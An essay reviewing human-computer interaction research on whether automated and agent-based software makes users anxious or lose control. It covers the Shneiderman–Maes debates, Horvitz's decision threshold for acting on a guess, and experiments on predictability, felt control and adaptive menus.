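# User anxiety and loss of control in automated systems: interface design, trust, awareness and automation surprise

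## What Shneiderman observed and how it can be tested

Ben Shneiderman wrote in his 1997 paper *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* that designers of software agents believe they are making something lifelike and smart, while users "may feel anxious and unable to control these systems". He then headed the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland, and he wrote the paper for a conference on intelligent user interfaces. An agent here is software that acts on a user's behalf, partly on its own initiative, such as by filtering mail or suggesting a film without waiting for an instruction.

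The worry is part of a larger question about what happens to people when a machine takes over work they used to do by hand. Engineers have automated much of flying, driving and plant operation, and software companies now sell programs that carry out office work from a short written request. The person no longer does the detailed steps but still cares about the outcome and is often responsible for it. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, ask whether that person still understands what the machine is doing and can step in.

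Shneiderman hedged his sentence with "may" and cited no study for it, although a few paragraphs earlier he had faulted the advocates of adaptive software for having "little empirical evidence" that it worked. He instead gave historical examples, noting that pilots disengage their automatic piloting devices and that owners of video recorders do not believe they can program them to record a future show. Neither example is about anxiety. Switching off an autopilot is a choice about what equipment to use. A video recorder neither adapts nor takes any initiative, and its owner lacks confidence because it is hard to operate.

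### From surprise to anxiety

Just before that sentence, Shneiderman described how the anxiety might arise in adaptive systems with no human face. Such a system keeps a record of how someone works, called a user model, and changes itself to suit them. One proposal at the time was to track how fast a person picks items from a menu and add advanced items once their speed suggested skill. Other proposals would have reordered the items.

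For example, an accountant who has used the same menu for a month might open it one morning to find everything in a new place, and stop work to see what has happened. On Shneiderman's account, she may then become anxious because she may be unable to predict the next change, interpret the last one or restore the old menu.

Those failures need different fixes. A note explaining the new order would help her interpret it but would not restore the old menu. An undo command would restore the menu without helping her predict what it will look like tomorrow. Asking her permission before each change would make the changes predictable. Shneiderman thought this idea was helpful, but he expected the interruptions to annoy users and break their concentration.

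Shneiderman saw a problem with adaptation when it changes the interface a person uses. He accepted adaptation that users don't see. When a driver turns a car's ignition key, for example, complex algorithms adjust to engine temperature and air pressure, but the driver turns the key the same way each time and gets the same result.

Good (1981), in *Etude and the Folklore of User Interface Design*, had already described operators of obscure computer systems who could not foresee what their own commands would do. They felt tense and uncertain, and they grew timid for fear of making an error they could not reverse. Etude, a text editor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), therefore had undo, cancel and help keys. The operators were not dealing with an agent, so if Good was right, software can frighten people without doing anything on its own. Shneiderman added the case of a system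 that changes without the user asking it to. In a January 1993 column for the magazine *IEEE Software*, he had complained that users of "intelligent" machines often do not know what the machine will do next. There he did cite usability studies at Maryland as evidence that users want mastery and understanding, but that finding does not show that they become anxious without them.

More generally, according to the chapter *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, people feel comfortable and in control of their world to the degree that they succeed at things like predicting what will happen next.

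### Finding a film in two ways

Shneiderman's preferred alternative was direct manipulation, in which the user acts on visible objects through quick, small, reversible steps whose effects show at once. He claimed, among other benefits, that users feel less anxiety because they can understand the system and easily reverse their actions. In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) quoted an early version of his list of benefits and asked, "Can this really be true?" They saw promise in the method but argued that a checklist of features was unlikely to explain directness, because directness is itself an impression and comes partly from the user adapting to the system.

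FilmFinder, described in Ahlberg and Shneiderman's *Visual Information Seeking*, applies the method to choosing a film. It shows each film as a coloured dot, with the year along the bottom and popularity up the side. Users set the length, rating, category, actor and director with sliders and buttons, and the dots change as they do so. The paper gives the example of an imaginary family, the Johnsons, who want something popular and recent for Saturday night. They choose some categories and then Sean Connery, which cuts about 2,000 films to 25. They open the card for *Murder on the Orient Express*, realise they have seen it, and use its cast list to start again. Mr Johnson wants Anthony Perkins, Mrs Johnson wants Ingrid Bergman, and they find one film with both. At every step they can see what a choice did and reverse it. Once a user picks Ingmar Bergman as director, the actor slider offers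 only people who appear in his films, which helps prevent searches with no results. Ahlberg and Shneiderman did not report a trial of FilmFinder with real families.

The other way is to let software choose. In the debates published as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory described Firefly, an agent that tracks a person's tastes and suggests films they may like without being asked. Suppose the Johnsons use something similar, and on Saturday it suggests a Western. It may have done so because the children watched two last month, or because other people with similar tastes enjoyed the film. The family can turn it down, but unless the designers have provided a way, they cannot see which past choice led to the suggestion or what to change to get a better one next week.

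Like the accountant, the Johnsons have trouble predicting and interpreting the system's behaviour. But a bad suggestion would only waste an evening, so they probably wouldn't worry about it. The same opacity would be more serious in a program that moves money or flies an aeroplane, so a test of Shneiderman's idea has to take account of what the user stands to lose.

### Felt control, actual control and anxiety

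Shneiderman wrote that users may feel anxious and may feel unable to control the system, but he left open whether they can control it. Felt control is a person's sense of being able to direct and stop a system. Actual control is what the person can make the system do, stop doing or undo in the time available. Anxiety is an emotional state that may occur when a person has too little of either kind of control, or enough of both.

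An accident at one of the 1997 debates shows the difference between feeling in control and having control. Alan Wexelblat photographed the stage with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, not knowing that it focused on whatever lay in a narrow area at the centre of the picture. That happened to be a poster in the background, and almost all the photographs were unusable. Wexelblat presumably felt in control and at ease, though he had almost no control over the sharpness of his subjects. A beginner using a text editor with a good undo command may be in the opposite position, able to reverse every mistake but still afraid of losing the document.

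In *Human Factors Experiments in Designing Interactive Systems* (1979), Shneiderman observed that small computers with floppy disks gave people a stronger feeling of control than sharing a large remote machine did, although failures and lost files were probably more common on the small computers. He also thought that the desire for control grows with experience, and that novices and children are perfectly willing to follow the computer's instructions. If so, a study that recruits only beginners could miss the people most likely to resent an agent.

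Because the three can change independently, researchers have to measure them separately. Psychologists distinguish state anxiety, how anxious someone is at a given time, from trait anxiety, how prone to anxiety that person is. Good (1982) measured state anxiety with a standard questionnaire of twenty items such as "I feel calm", each scored from 1 to 4, for a total of 20 to 80. Twenty-one office workers with no experience of word processing typed and corrected a business letter on Etude and on an electric typewriter. Their average scores were nearly the same, 40.95 after Etude and 41.33 after the typewriter, even though the letter took more than twice as long to type on Etude.

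Good warned against reading much into a null result. The comparison also cannot show whether undo calms people when a machine behaves unexpectedly, because a typewriter predictably does what its keys indicate. It does suggest that being slow on an unfamiliar system need not, by itself, raise anxiety.

### The vocabulary of automation

Much of the research on automation concerns operators, such as pilots and drivers, and it has its own terms. In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed. A driver does this when she uses adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a chosen speed but slows it behind other traffic. Her mental model is her working idea of how the system behaves, which she uses to predict what it will do.

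A mode is a system state that determines how the system behaves and what a given input does. For example, the "resume" button on a cruise control returns the car to its stored speed when the system is on standby, but may do nothing when it is off. Mode awareness means knowing which mode the system is in, what that implies and which mode will follow.

Now suppose the driver has followed a slow lorry for ten minutes. The lorry turns off, and the cruise control accelerates the car towards a speed she set half an hour ago and has forgotten. This is an automation surprise, in which automation does something its operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator did expect. It can happen even when the equipment works as its engineers intended, as it did here. The driver also need not feel anxious or lose control of the car, since she may simply brake. Whether she brakes in time depends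 partly on her situation awareness, which is how well she perceives what is happening, understands it and anticipates what comes next. This includes her awareness of the cyclist at the next junction as well as of the cruise control.

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system do the task or following its advice. A tired driver may rely on a cruise control she does not much trust. Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable it is. A driver can trust a system too much or too little for how reliable it is.

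### Four claims and the evidence that bears on them

Shneiderman's observation, taken with the mechanism he proposed for it, contains four claims, any of which could be true without the others:

1. Designers aim at lifelike systems and misjudge how users will react.
2. Unpredictable behaviour makes users anxious.
3. A lifelike design adds to the anxiety.
4. Users of these systems do lose control, whatever they feel.

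Shneiderman had some evidence of designers' aims. Apple's 1987 video of its imagined Knowledge Navigator portrayed the agent as a helpful young man in a bow tie, and Microsoft's BOB program put cartoon characters on the screen. To show that the designers had misjudged, he cited commercial failures, including BOB and human-like bank terminals. That is weak evidence, because a product can fail for reasons unrelated to its human-like design. Videos, papers and interviews can establish what designers wanted, but showing that they were wrong requires evidence of users' own reactions.

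Lifelike design needs its own test because an interface without a face can surprise users and make them anxious just as easily. In the 1997 debates, Shneiderman dropped his earlier hedge and said that human-like representation "increases anxiety about computer usage". His 1979 complaint was about suspicion rather than anxiety. He wrote that when a bank terminal greets customers with "HOW CAN I HELP YOU?", they come to see it as a deception after a while and start to wonder how else the bank has deceived them.

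Automation does not necessarily cause an actual loss of control. Shneiderman (2020) later argued in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that good design can give people high levels of both automation and control. To find out whether users have control of a particular system, evaluators have to check what users can stop or undo, and how quickly.

Experiments with ordinary users are the best way to establish causes. A researcher can give two groups the same program, make it unpredictable for one of them, and compare their anxiety and felt control, or keep the program's behaviour the same and add a face for one group. But volunteers with nothing at stake may stay calm throughout. Richard Hartley ran into this problem when he had business students enter data through two simulated computer dialogues, one that gave them considerable control and one that gave them very little. He was testing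 the theory that people become anxious when software doesn't match their attitude to control, and that this anxiety then affects their performance. He found no support for the theory, but he attributed this to his failure to produce any anxiety, so the result is little evidence against it.

Laboratory and simulator studies of operators include skill, time pressure and measurable outcomes, such as how many seconds a person needs to take over. They are well suited to studying actual control, but they reveal anxiety only if researchers measure it. Formal models describe a system's modes mathematically, so analysts can compare them with what the user would expect and find where a surprise is possible. They don't show how often people will encounter the surprise or how they will feel.

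Researchers can survey thousands of people about their worries, but someone who reports anxiety about automation in general may never have used the system being studied. Records of everyday use show when people rely on a program and when they interrupt it, but not why. A person who never interrupts may trust the program, be too busy to look, or not know how to stop it. Accident investigations give the most detailed evidence of lost control in high-stakes situations. But investigators start with failures, so they cannot say how often the same system behaved well, and a recording of what an operator did and said gives only hints of how anxious that person was.

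## The argument between direct control and delegated agents

### Shneiderman's case for user control

Shneiderman's worry about anxious users was part of a longer argument against letting software act on a guess. His premise was that users strongly want to control and master a system, and that they can only master one they can predict. Someone who knows what a command will do can choose it deliberately, accept responsibility for the result and feel some satisfaction when it works. He expected users to quickly lose trust in a program that usually inferred their wishes correctly but sometimes got them wrong.

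Shneiderman told the audience at the 1997 debates that responsibility would be the central issue. Suppose an accounts program pays an invoice twice. If a clerk ordered the second payment, or saw it waiting and could have stopped it, her employer can fairly ask her to explain. If the program inferred from past months that she would want to pay, responsibility is harder to assign, because she never made the choice and the programmer never saw the invoice. Shneiderman complained that advocates of agents usually avoided this subject and that their designs rarely let users monitor an agent or see what it had inferred about them. Designers of financial, medical and military systems, by contrast, gave operators detailed feedback because the operators accepted responsibility for what the computer did.

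Shneiderman proposed replacing the inferred user model with a control panel. HyperCard, a program for building linked screens of text and pictures, had usage levels that ran from browsing to writing scripts. Users started at level 1 and moved up when they chose to, not when the software judged them ready. Shneiderman observed that many people happily remain experts at level 1 of a complex system, which he counted in favour of letting them choose. Staying at level 1 also means that some of them never find a feature they would have liked.

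Shneiderman accepted delegation as long as the user spelled out the task. A driver programs a car radio by holding down a button to store a station, and he wanted users to automate office work in the same way, by carrying out the steps once and recording them. They would need to be able to halt the recorded procedure, resume it and undo any damage. He doubted that software could easily work out what people intend, or that a vague statement of a goal would usually be enough. That doubt now looks weaker than the rest of his case, since companies sell agents that work from short written requests, but his point about responsibility doesn't depend on it.

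At the debates, Shneiderman supported his case for direct control with a display that plotted 4,700 young offenders in Maryland by age and by the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan (Shneiderman and Maes). The rules allowed 25 days, and many cases had taken far longer. The display also showed odd yellow lines, which his group first took for a bug. When they clicked on the points, they found that the police had brought in all these young people in one county, on one day, for possessing narcotics. He argued that it would be hard to program an agent to look for a pattern like that. The example works well for exploring records that someone has already put in order, but it has little bearing on chores that people would rather not do at all.

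### Maes's case for delegation

In Shneiderman and Maes, Pattie Maes gives three reasons why people would have to delegate chores of that kind. First, a computer twenty years earlier held a limited number of files, each where its user had put it, but by 1997 the screen showed a network that other people were constantly changing and that had no structure a designer could draw. Second, the typical user had changed from a trained professional to a consumer who could not program a video recorder. Third, people had more and more things to keep track of, and an overloaded person has to delegate some of them.

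Shneiderman had used the same example of owners baffled by their video recorders to show that people avoid complicated machines. The example fits both arguments, so it doesn't help decide between them.

One of Maes's examples was Kasbah, a marketplace in which agents bought and sold second-hand goods. A student selling a CD could tell an agent to ask for $12, accept no less than $9, take up to two months and hold the price until near the end. Maes's group had tested Kasbah with 200 people and was preparing to offer it across MIT. The student doesn't see the haggling, but she sets its limits, so an agent that bargains badly can sell the CD for at most $3 less than her asking price. Kasbah is close to what Shneiderman wanted because users state their wishes instead of leaving the program to infer them.

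According to the press release from CHI 97 (1997), the conference that hosted the second debate, the argument for direct manipulation was that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. Maes answered that it depends on the task. She said she wouldn't fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so. She tells a mechanic what she wants done and doesn't mind giving up control over the details, as long as the job turns out more or less right and saves her time. She thought people sometimes want to be couch potatoes even when choosing a film.

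The comparison between software agents and car mechanics is persuasive in showing that delegation saves effort, but a car owner has safeguards when she gives up control. She can tell whether the engine starts, refuse to pay for work she did not order, and identify who is to blame. An agent that answers her mail provides these safeguards only if someone has built them in.

Maes also responded to a criticism she attributed to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, that agents make their users dumb. She agreed that someone who never fixes a car will not learn how, but she thought this was not a problem as long as there is always an agent available or a motoring association to call. Such help is available to a driver waiting at the roadside, but not to a pilot who has seconds to take over from an autopilot.

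Her own condition for delegation was that people "must never feel out of control". She evidently meant actual control as well as the feeling of it, since she said in her closing remarks that users must be able to understand what the agent does, control it as far as they wish, and bypass it altogether. Taken literally, though, the quoted condition covers only the feeling, which a reassuring display could produce even if users had no control over the agent.

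### What each of them conceded

Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on adaptation. His paper had accepted adaptation that users don't see, as in a car's engine. He told the audience that when someone saves a file, the computer decides where on the disk to put it and how to compress it, while she sees only that she has saved it and can get it back. He allowed that hidden algorithms in agents might do some good in the same way, and he spoke well of collaborative filtering, which Firefly used to predict a person's tastes from those of similar people.

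Hiding the adaptation works well for files because it doesn't change the result. With recommendations, the hidden adaptation produces the result, so the list of films can change from day to day for reasons the user cannot see, even if every button on the page stays where it was. That may be why he gave only half a point, though he did not say so.

Maes also made concessions. She agreed that the most successful agents so far were nearly invisible and had no cartoon character. She acknowledged that an agent could never predict every film she might like, so she would still need a good interface for looking films up. She accepted that people should take responsibility for their agents, but did not see why this was a bigger problem for agents than for other software. She also suggested adding an agent to FilmFinder, Shneiderman's film display, to highlight the regions it predicted a user would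 like. A bad guess would do almost no harm, because every film would still be on the screen.

Part of the disagreement was over the word "agent". Shneiderman said that he could not find the agents on Firefly's website and praised it as a lovely direct manipulation environment. Maes replied that the agent was there whether or not anyone could see it. She attributed the rest of the disagreement to the different problems they had studied. He worked with professional users and well-organised data, while she had in mind people who spent a couple of hours a week on the disorderly World Wide Web.

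An audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems. Maes said she had kept to applications where a mistake does little harm, because it would be very hard to make agents that are always right. Shneiderman said that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do are likely to switch it off in an emergency, even if it could have helped them. By the end, the two nearly agreed about films and web pages, but neither had brought a study comparing people who delegated a task with people who did it themselves. Shneiderman closed by begging the audience to run such studies.

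### Norman on assurance and reassurance

Donald Norman, who with Hutchins and Hollan had questioned Shneiderman's list of the benefits of direct manipulation, had already separated two requirements that Maes's condition combines. In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, Norman (1994) argued that agents would need a technical solution, with engineers guaranteeing that the agents really were under control, and a social one, with designers reassuring users that everything was going to plan.

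Safety and the feeling of control can exist without each other. A well-tested program that works in silence may be safe and still leave its owner uneasy. Norman describes the opposite case in his discussion of privacy. He had seen a demonstration of an agent that arrived in an email message, asked permission to search the recipient's address book, and sent the information back to the sender. The demonstration was benign, but he pointed out that a request could describe one action while the program carried out another. A recipient who clicked "yes" to such a request would feel in charge while the program did something they had not approved.

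Norman argued that reassurance comes from a conceptual model, an understanding of what the agent is doing and why. This model should make people confident that they can find out what the agent has done for them, that private matters will stay private, and that the agent will take no expensive or unwanted action without explicit permission. People should also be able to trace the agent's actions and undo them. Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide all this.

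He expected people to want a report of every action at first but to find this annoying as they gained experience, so he thought they should be able to reduce the reporting. He thought they would still want the full record to be available, just as people like to be able to check a bank statement that seldom contains an error. This seems right about what makes people comfortable, but someone who has reduced the reporting because nothing has gone wrong will be slower to notice a failure.

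### Horvitz's rule for acting on a guess

Designers who let software act on guesses have to decide how good a guess must be. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz cited the Shneiderman and Maes debate and proposed combining the two approaches. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the program can take the next step. Horvitz's twelve design principles say, for example, that designers should automate a task only when that is more valuable than doing it by hand, and that users should be able to start and stop the automation directly. The program should do less when it is uncertain, and a wrong guess should cause the user little trouble.

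Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft Research, tried the principles out in LookOut, a program that helped people arrange meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to see her calendar or make an appointment. It based the estimate on the words in the message, after training on about 1,000 examples, half of them relevant to scheduling. It then did nothing, asked her, or filled in a draft appointment for her to correct. If it could not identify the day, it opened the calendar at the likely week. She could always call up LookOut herself through an icon.

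The choice between acting and waiting is a calculation. There are four possible outcomes, because the program either acts or doesn't and the user either wants the action or doesn't. Each outcome gets a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. Let *p* be the probability that she wants the action. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

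Acting: *p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted)

Not acting: *p* × u(no act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(no act, unwanted)

Horvitz plotted the two as straight lines and called the probability at which they cross *p\**. Setting the expressions equal and solving for *p* gives

*p\** = C / (C + B)

Here C is the utility lost by acting when the user doesn't want the program to act, u(no act, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). B is the utility gained by acting when she does, u(act, wanted) − u(no act, wanted). The program should act when *p* is greater than *p\**.

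For example, suppose a user gets a message proposing lunch on Thursday, and LookOut can open a draft appointment. Using invented utilities, say that opening a draft she wants is worth 1, and so is leaving her alone when she doesn't want one. If she wants an appointment and the program does nothing, she has to make it herself, which is worth 0.4. An unwanted draft that covers the message she was reading is worth 0. Then C is 1 and B is 0.6, so the threshold is 1 / 1.6, or 0.625.

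If she can press a key to remove the draft at once, an unwanted draft is only a small nuisance, worth perhaps 0.6. C falls to 0.4, B is still 0.6, and the threshold falls to 0.4. Horvitz's own example of a less disruptive mistake was an unwanted appointment window on a larger screen, where it hides less of what the user is reading. He also noted that the threshold rises when the user is deep in another task and falls when she is in a hurry, because doing the job by hand is then more of a burden.

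Shneiderman recommended reversible actions because they make people less anxious, but under Horvitz's rule, an undo key also justifies a program's acting on weaker evidence. A program with a threshold of 0.4 will open a draft when it estimates only a 45% chance that the user wants one. If its estimates are accurate, it will be wrong in 55% of such cases. The user can reverse each mistake but will see more of them.

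### When to ask first

A program can also ask the user before acting, and Horvitz gave this option two utilities, one for when the user wants the action and one for when they don't. A question usually bothers a user who doesn't want the action less than the action itself would, but it serves a user who does want it less well than acting immediately. Asking is therefore often best when the program has some evidence that the user wants the action, but not enough to act without checking.

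If asking a question in the lunch example has a utility of 0.7 whether or not the user wants the appointment, the expected utilities are as follows.

| Probability that she wants it | Do nothing | Ask | Act, no undo | Act, easy undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

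Without undo, the program should wait when the probability is below 0.5, ask when it is between 0.5 and 0.7, and act above that. With undo, it should never ask, because either acting or waiting is always worth more than asking. At the new threshold of 0.4, acting and waiting are each worth 0.76, and at any other probability the better of the two is worth more than that. A program that opens drafts can therefore reasonably skip questions that a program sending invitations should ask, since the sender cannot take back an invitation once the guests have read it.

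The timing of an agent's offer of help also matters. Horvitz's group timed how long several people spent on a message before calling up the scheduling service, and found that they took longer with longer messages, up to a point. LookOut therefore waited before offering help.

### What the calculation leaves out

The rule has no separate term for anxiety or felt control. A designer could include them by lowering the utility of any action that startles users, even a correct one, but someone would first have to measure how much it startles them. LookOut came with default utilities, and users could change these or set the two thresholds directly. These threshold settings give users the sort of control panel Shneiderman wanted, although they still cannot tell in advance what probability the program will assign to the next message.

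That probability also changed as LookOut kept learning from its user, so its estimate for the same kind of message might be 0.60 one month and 0.65 the next. With a threshold of 0.625, a program that had always waited would then open the calendar, for no reason the user could see. The program would seem unpredictable to her even though each decision was correct by the rule.

The rule treats each decision separately, but trust builds up or breaks down over many decisions. If Shneiderman was right that a few wrong guesses make people distrust a program, then each mistake also lowers the value of later help, and C should be larger than a single decision would suggest. The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. A program that estimates 0.7 when the true chance is 0.5 will act too often, even if the utilities are well chosen.

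The calculation is even harder to rely on when the stakes are high. If an unwanted bank transfer does 99 times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the threshold for acting is a probability of 0.99 that the user wants the transfer. The designer then needs to know that when the program estimates 0.99, the true probability is not 0.97. An undo key helps only a user who notices the mistake while it is still reversible. The calculation also does not determine who is responsible for the transfer. Horvitz showed how to reason about when a program should take the initiative, but he did not report a trial of whether people felt or performed better with LookOut than without it.

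### High automation with high control

Shneiderman's 2021 essay *Human-Centered AI* recalled that Maes had been "advancing a vision of machine autonomy", which makes their earlier disagreement sound wider than it was. Maes had told the audience that she preferred not to use the term "autonomous agents", and had insisted that users be able to bypass the agents. By 2021, Shneiderman was arguing that it was a mistake to treat automation and control as a choice.

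In 2020 Shneiderman traced the mistaken assumption that more automation means less human control to a list of ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out a suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto, and at level 10 it acts without consulting the person. Shneiderman replaced this single scale with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, so that a design can be high on both.

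A modern phone camera is his neatest example. It adjusts focus, aperture and exposure by itself while the screen previews the picture. It still makes the kind of mistake that spoiled the photographs of the 1997 debate, such as focusing on a bush and blurring the person behind it. But the user can see this before she takes the picture and, if she knows how, touch the person's face on the screen to move the focus. The camera is more automated than the one used in 1997 and also gives her more control over the result.

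He described four designs for giving pain relief in hospital. A plain drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine, with little automation and little control. A more automated machine chooses the dose using the time of day and readings from the body, but it cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. A third device gives the patient a trigger and locks it for 6 to 10 minutes after each dose to prevent an overdose. The fourth design, which he preferred, combines these features. The patient squeezes a trigger, software selects a suitable dose and explains any limit, and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of the devices.

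Shneiderman thought the right level of human control depends on the task. An airbag has to deploy before anyone could approve it, while a pianist wants to play the notes herself. He warned that too much automation may leave people not knowing what a system is doing or how to override it, but also that too much human control lets them make fatal mistakes that a simple lock would prevent. Aircraft have such a lock on their reverse thrusters, which engage only after a sensor in the landing gear indicates that the plane is on the ground.

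### The objection that people cannot stay in control

Some developers reply that people make many mistakes and that few will ever learn the controls. The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022) reports both complaints and Shneiderman's answer that well-designed interfaces can deal with them. He calls the supposed trade-off a misguided "zero-sum game".

Automation can also weaken a person's ability to use the control she formally has. The better the machine works, the less she does, and the harder it becomes to stay alert and keep in practice. If so, the two axes are not independent, because raising automation eventually lowers actual control even if every override button stays in place. Near the end of the 2020 paper, Shneiderman lists the loss of skills and the difficulty of staying vigilant among the questions that remain. His best examples largely avoid these problems, since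 a photographer looks at every picture as she takes it and a lift passenger needs no skill that she could lose.

He also called for objective measures of control and autonomy, which the framework lacked. Without them, it is hard to place a design within it. In the preferred pain-relief device, the patient decides when to ask, the software sets the dose, and the staff can step in. The hospital may have more control than before, while the patient has less say over the dose than she had with the simple trigger. The argument could also become circular if people count a design as high in control when it works and as excessively automated when it fails. The framework is safest as a claim that a design can combine high control with high automation. The camera shows that this is possible, but not that the same combination is available for supervising a reactor or a team of software agents.

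*The Control Room for Agentic AI*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, raises a similar worry about teams of agents. It argues that when several agents write code, test it and review the results, the bottleneck shifts from production to the person's capacity to understand enough of what is happening to steer. More buttons would not increase that capacity, though a better summary of the agents' work might.

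Recent versions of the framework keep its basic structure. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) treats over-automation and over-control as separate risks, and the right mix of automation and control as dependent on context, such as whether a task needs quick action or gives people something to learn. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) relabels the automation axis "AI autonomy", which makes it less clear what high human control would consist of. A camera can automate a great deal while its user makes the decisions that matter to her, but a highly autonomous system makes more of those decisions itself. The paper proposes that the system operate within boundaries that people define.

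Its example is a trading algorithm that destabilises a market before anyone can react, which leaves the traders' authority meaningless. Shneiderman had pointed out in 2020 that, with adequate logs, market managers can often repair the damage from such crashes. Both points are fair, but the first concerns control during a crash and the second concerns the ability to undo part of it afterwards.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) objects most strongly to systems that write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. It also warns that misplaced trust makes other dangers worse. For example, if a user trusts an agent with confidential information and an outsider hijacks it, the theft can damage her finances and reputation.

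Maes remains optimistic about agents but has developed a similar worry. In an early 2025 interview, reported in Rogers's *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, she called the engineers who build them "extremely naive" about how people and computers interact. She described users who trust AI tools' answers when they shouldn't, whereas Shneiderman had pictured users too anxious to rely on their agents.

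## Experiments on predictability and the feeling of control

Psychologists used bursts of loud noise to test how predictability and control affect people, long before anyone ran such experiments with software agents. Later experiments used menus, a flight simulator, forecasting algorithms and agents built on language models.

Hardly any of these experiments measured anxiety itself. The stress researchers recorded blood pressure, stress hormones and how soon people gave up on a puzzle. The software researchers mostly recorded speed, preference, trust or felt control, and in the experiments described here, none of them reported scores from an anxiety questionnaire like the one Good gave his office workers. The software experiments can therefore test whether unpredictable or self-acting software makes people feel less in control, but they provide little evidence on whether that feeling turns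 into anxiety.

### A button that nobody pressed

In 1972 David Glass and Jerome Singer published experiments in which people worked on problems while loud noise started and stopped at irregular times. People soon got used to the noise, and their work suffered only briefly. But after the noise had ended, they gave up sooner on frustrating tasks and performed worse. These after-effects were smaller in people who believed they could stop the noise and in people who heard it at predictable times.

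*Gender Differences in Biobehavioral Aftereffects of Stress* (Klein, Faraday and colleagues, 2004) repeated the procedure with 62 adults. Two-thirds of them did arithmetic and comparison problems for 25 minutes while loudspeakers played 25 bursts of overlapping voices and office machines at more than 100 decibels. Half of these people were told that they could end the noise at any point by pressing a button beside the chair, but that the experimenters would prefer they didn't. The other half had the same button, but nobody mentioned it. The remaining third of the participants heard no noise.

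Nobody pressed the button, so both noise groups heard the same amount of noise and differed only in what they believed they could do about it. During the noise, the two groups had similar blood pressure and performed similarly on the problems. Afterwards, the people who knew about the button had lower average blood pressure and heart rate. Women who had not been told about it were also more frustrated than women who had, but Klein and colleagues did not find this difference in men. With only about ten men and ten women in each group, the difference between the sexes could easily be due to chance.

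In *Aftereffects Associated with One or Two Stressors*, Collins, Baum and Singer studied control that people had to keep using. Participants solved arithmetic problems aloud while noise, or noise and a strobe light, came on 18 times without warning. Some could stop it by typing a sequence of numbers on a keypad. Others were told that a sequence would work, but none did. Afterwards, people with a working keypad found about 60% of the errors in a proofreading test and kept trying to solve a letter puzzle for 165 seconds, compared with 49% and 85 seconds for the others. People without control also had a larger rise in adrenaline.

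In a third condition, people could stop the noise but not the light. They did better afterwards than people who could stop neither, and Collins and colleagues found no significant difference between them and people who could stop both. This suggests that some control may help nearly as much as complete control. But a working keypad also cut the noise short, so part of the benefit may have come from hearing less of it. The people without control had also spent 21 minutes typing sequences into a keypad that did nothing, which would be frustrating even without the noise, much like repeatedly clicking a "cancel" button that has no effect.

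Predictability and control are easy to confuse, because someone who can stop a noise also knows when it will end. The 1979 review *Controllability and Human Stress* reports that when people with and without control could predict an unpleasant event equally well, those with control were still less aroused while they waited for it. Control that people had but did not use also seemed to help, although the review notes weak methods and gaps in the evidence.

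These experiments partly support Shneiderman's mechanism. They show that having a way to stop something unpleasant can reduce its ill effects even when people don't use it, which is a good argument for a visible stop button. They also suggest that researchers who observe people only while they use a program may miss ill effects that appear later. But the experiments used noise of more than 100 decibels, which is unpleasant even when it is predictable. A menu that has moved is at most a nuisance, and the experiments cannot show that such a small surprise has any after-effects.

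### Menus that rearrange themselves

Menus allow a more direct test because a researcher can keep the commands the same and change only their order. In *Dynamic versus Static Menus*, Mitchell and Shneiderman (1989) had 63 people complete 24 tasks with a menu-driven program. The menu items stayed in a fixed order for twelve tasks, while for the other twelve the program kept moving the most frequently chosen items to the top. In the first set of tasks, people with the moving menu were significantly slower than people with the fixed one. The type of menu made no difference to speed in the second set. When asked which menu they preferred, 81% chose the fixed one.

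The early slowness makes sense because a person who has learned that "print" is the fourth item can go straight to it, but if the order keeps changing she has to read the list again. The preference for fixed menus supports Shneiderman's view that people dislike this kind of adaptation, though they may have disliked it because they had to search, not because they felt out of control.

Findlater and McGrenere (2004), in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, tested three versions of a menu with 27 people. Each version had four items set apart at the top for quick access. In one version, these items never changed. In another, the program chose them based on how often and how recently the person had used them. In the third, the person chose them. People were significantly faster with the fixed version than with the one the program controlled. The version they controlled themselves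 was not significantly slower than the fixed one under some conditions, and most of them preferred it overall.

That is close to the control panel Shneiderman wanted. Most of these users were happy for the menu to change as long as they made the changes. But users who picked the four items themselves also knew what they were. This menu was therefore both more controllable and more predictable than the adaptive one, so the comparison cannot show whether users valued the control or the predictability.

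Unlike these two studies, *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos et al., 2008) varied how good the program's guesses were. The program copied commands it predicted the user would need onto an extra toolbar and left the originals in place. The experiment varied how often the needed command was on the toolbar and, separately, whether the program chose commands by a rule that users could easily follow.

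Both kinds of improvement made people considerably more satisfied but, to the researchers' surprise, accuracy had the larger effect on speed, toolbar use and some of the satisfaction ratings. This counts against a strong version of Shneiderman's argument, that users will reject a helpful program because they cannot tell what it will do next. If the toolbar shows the right command often enough, people look at it, even if they can't say why a particular command is there.

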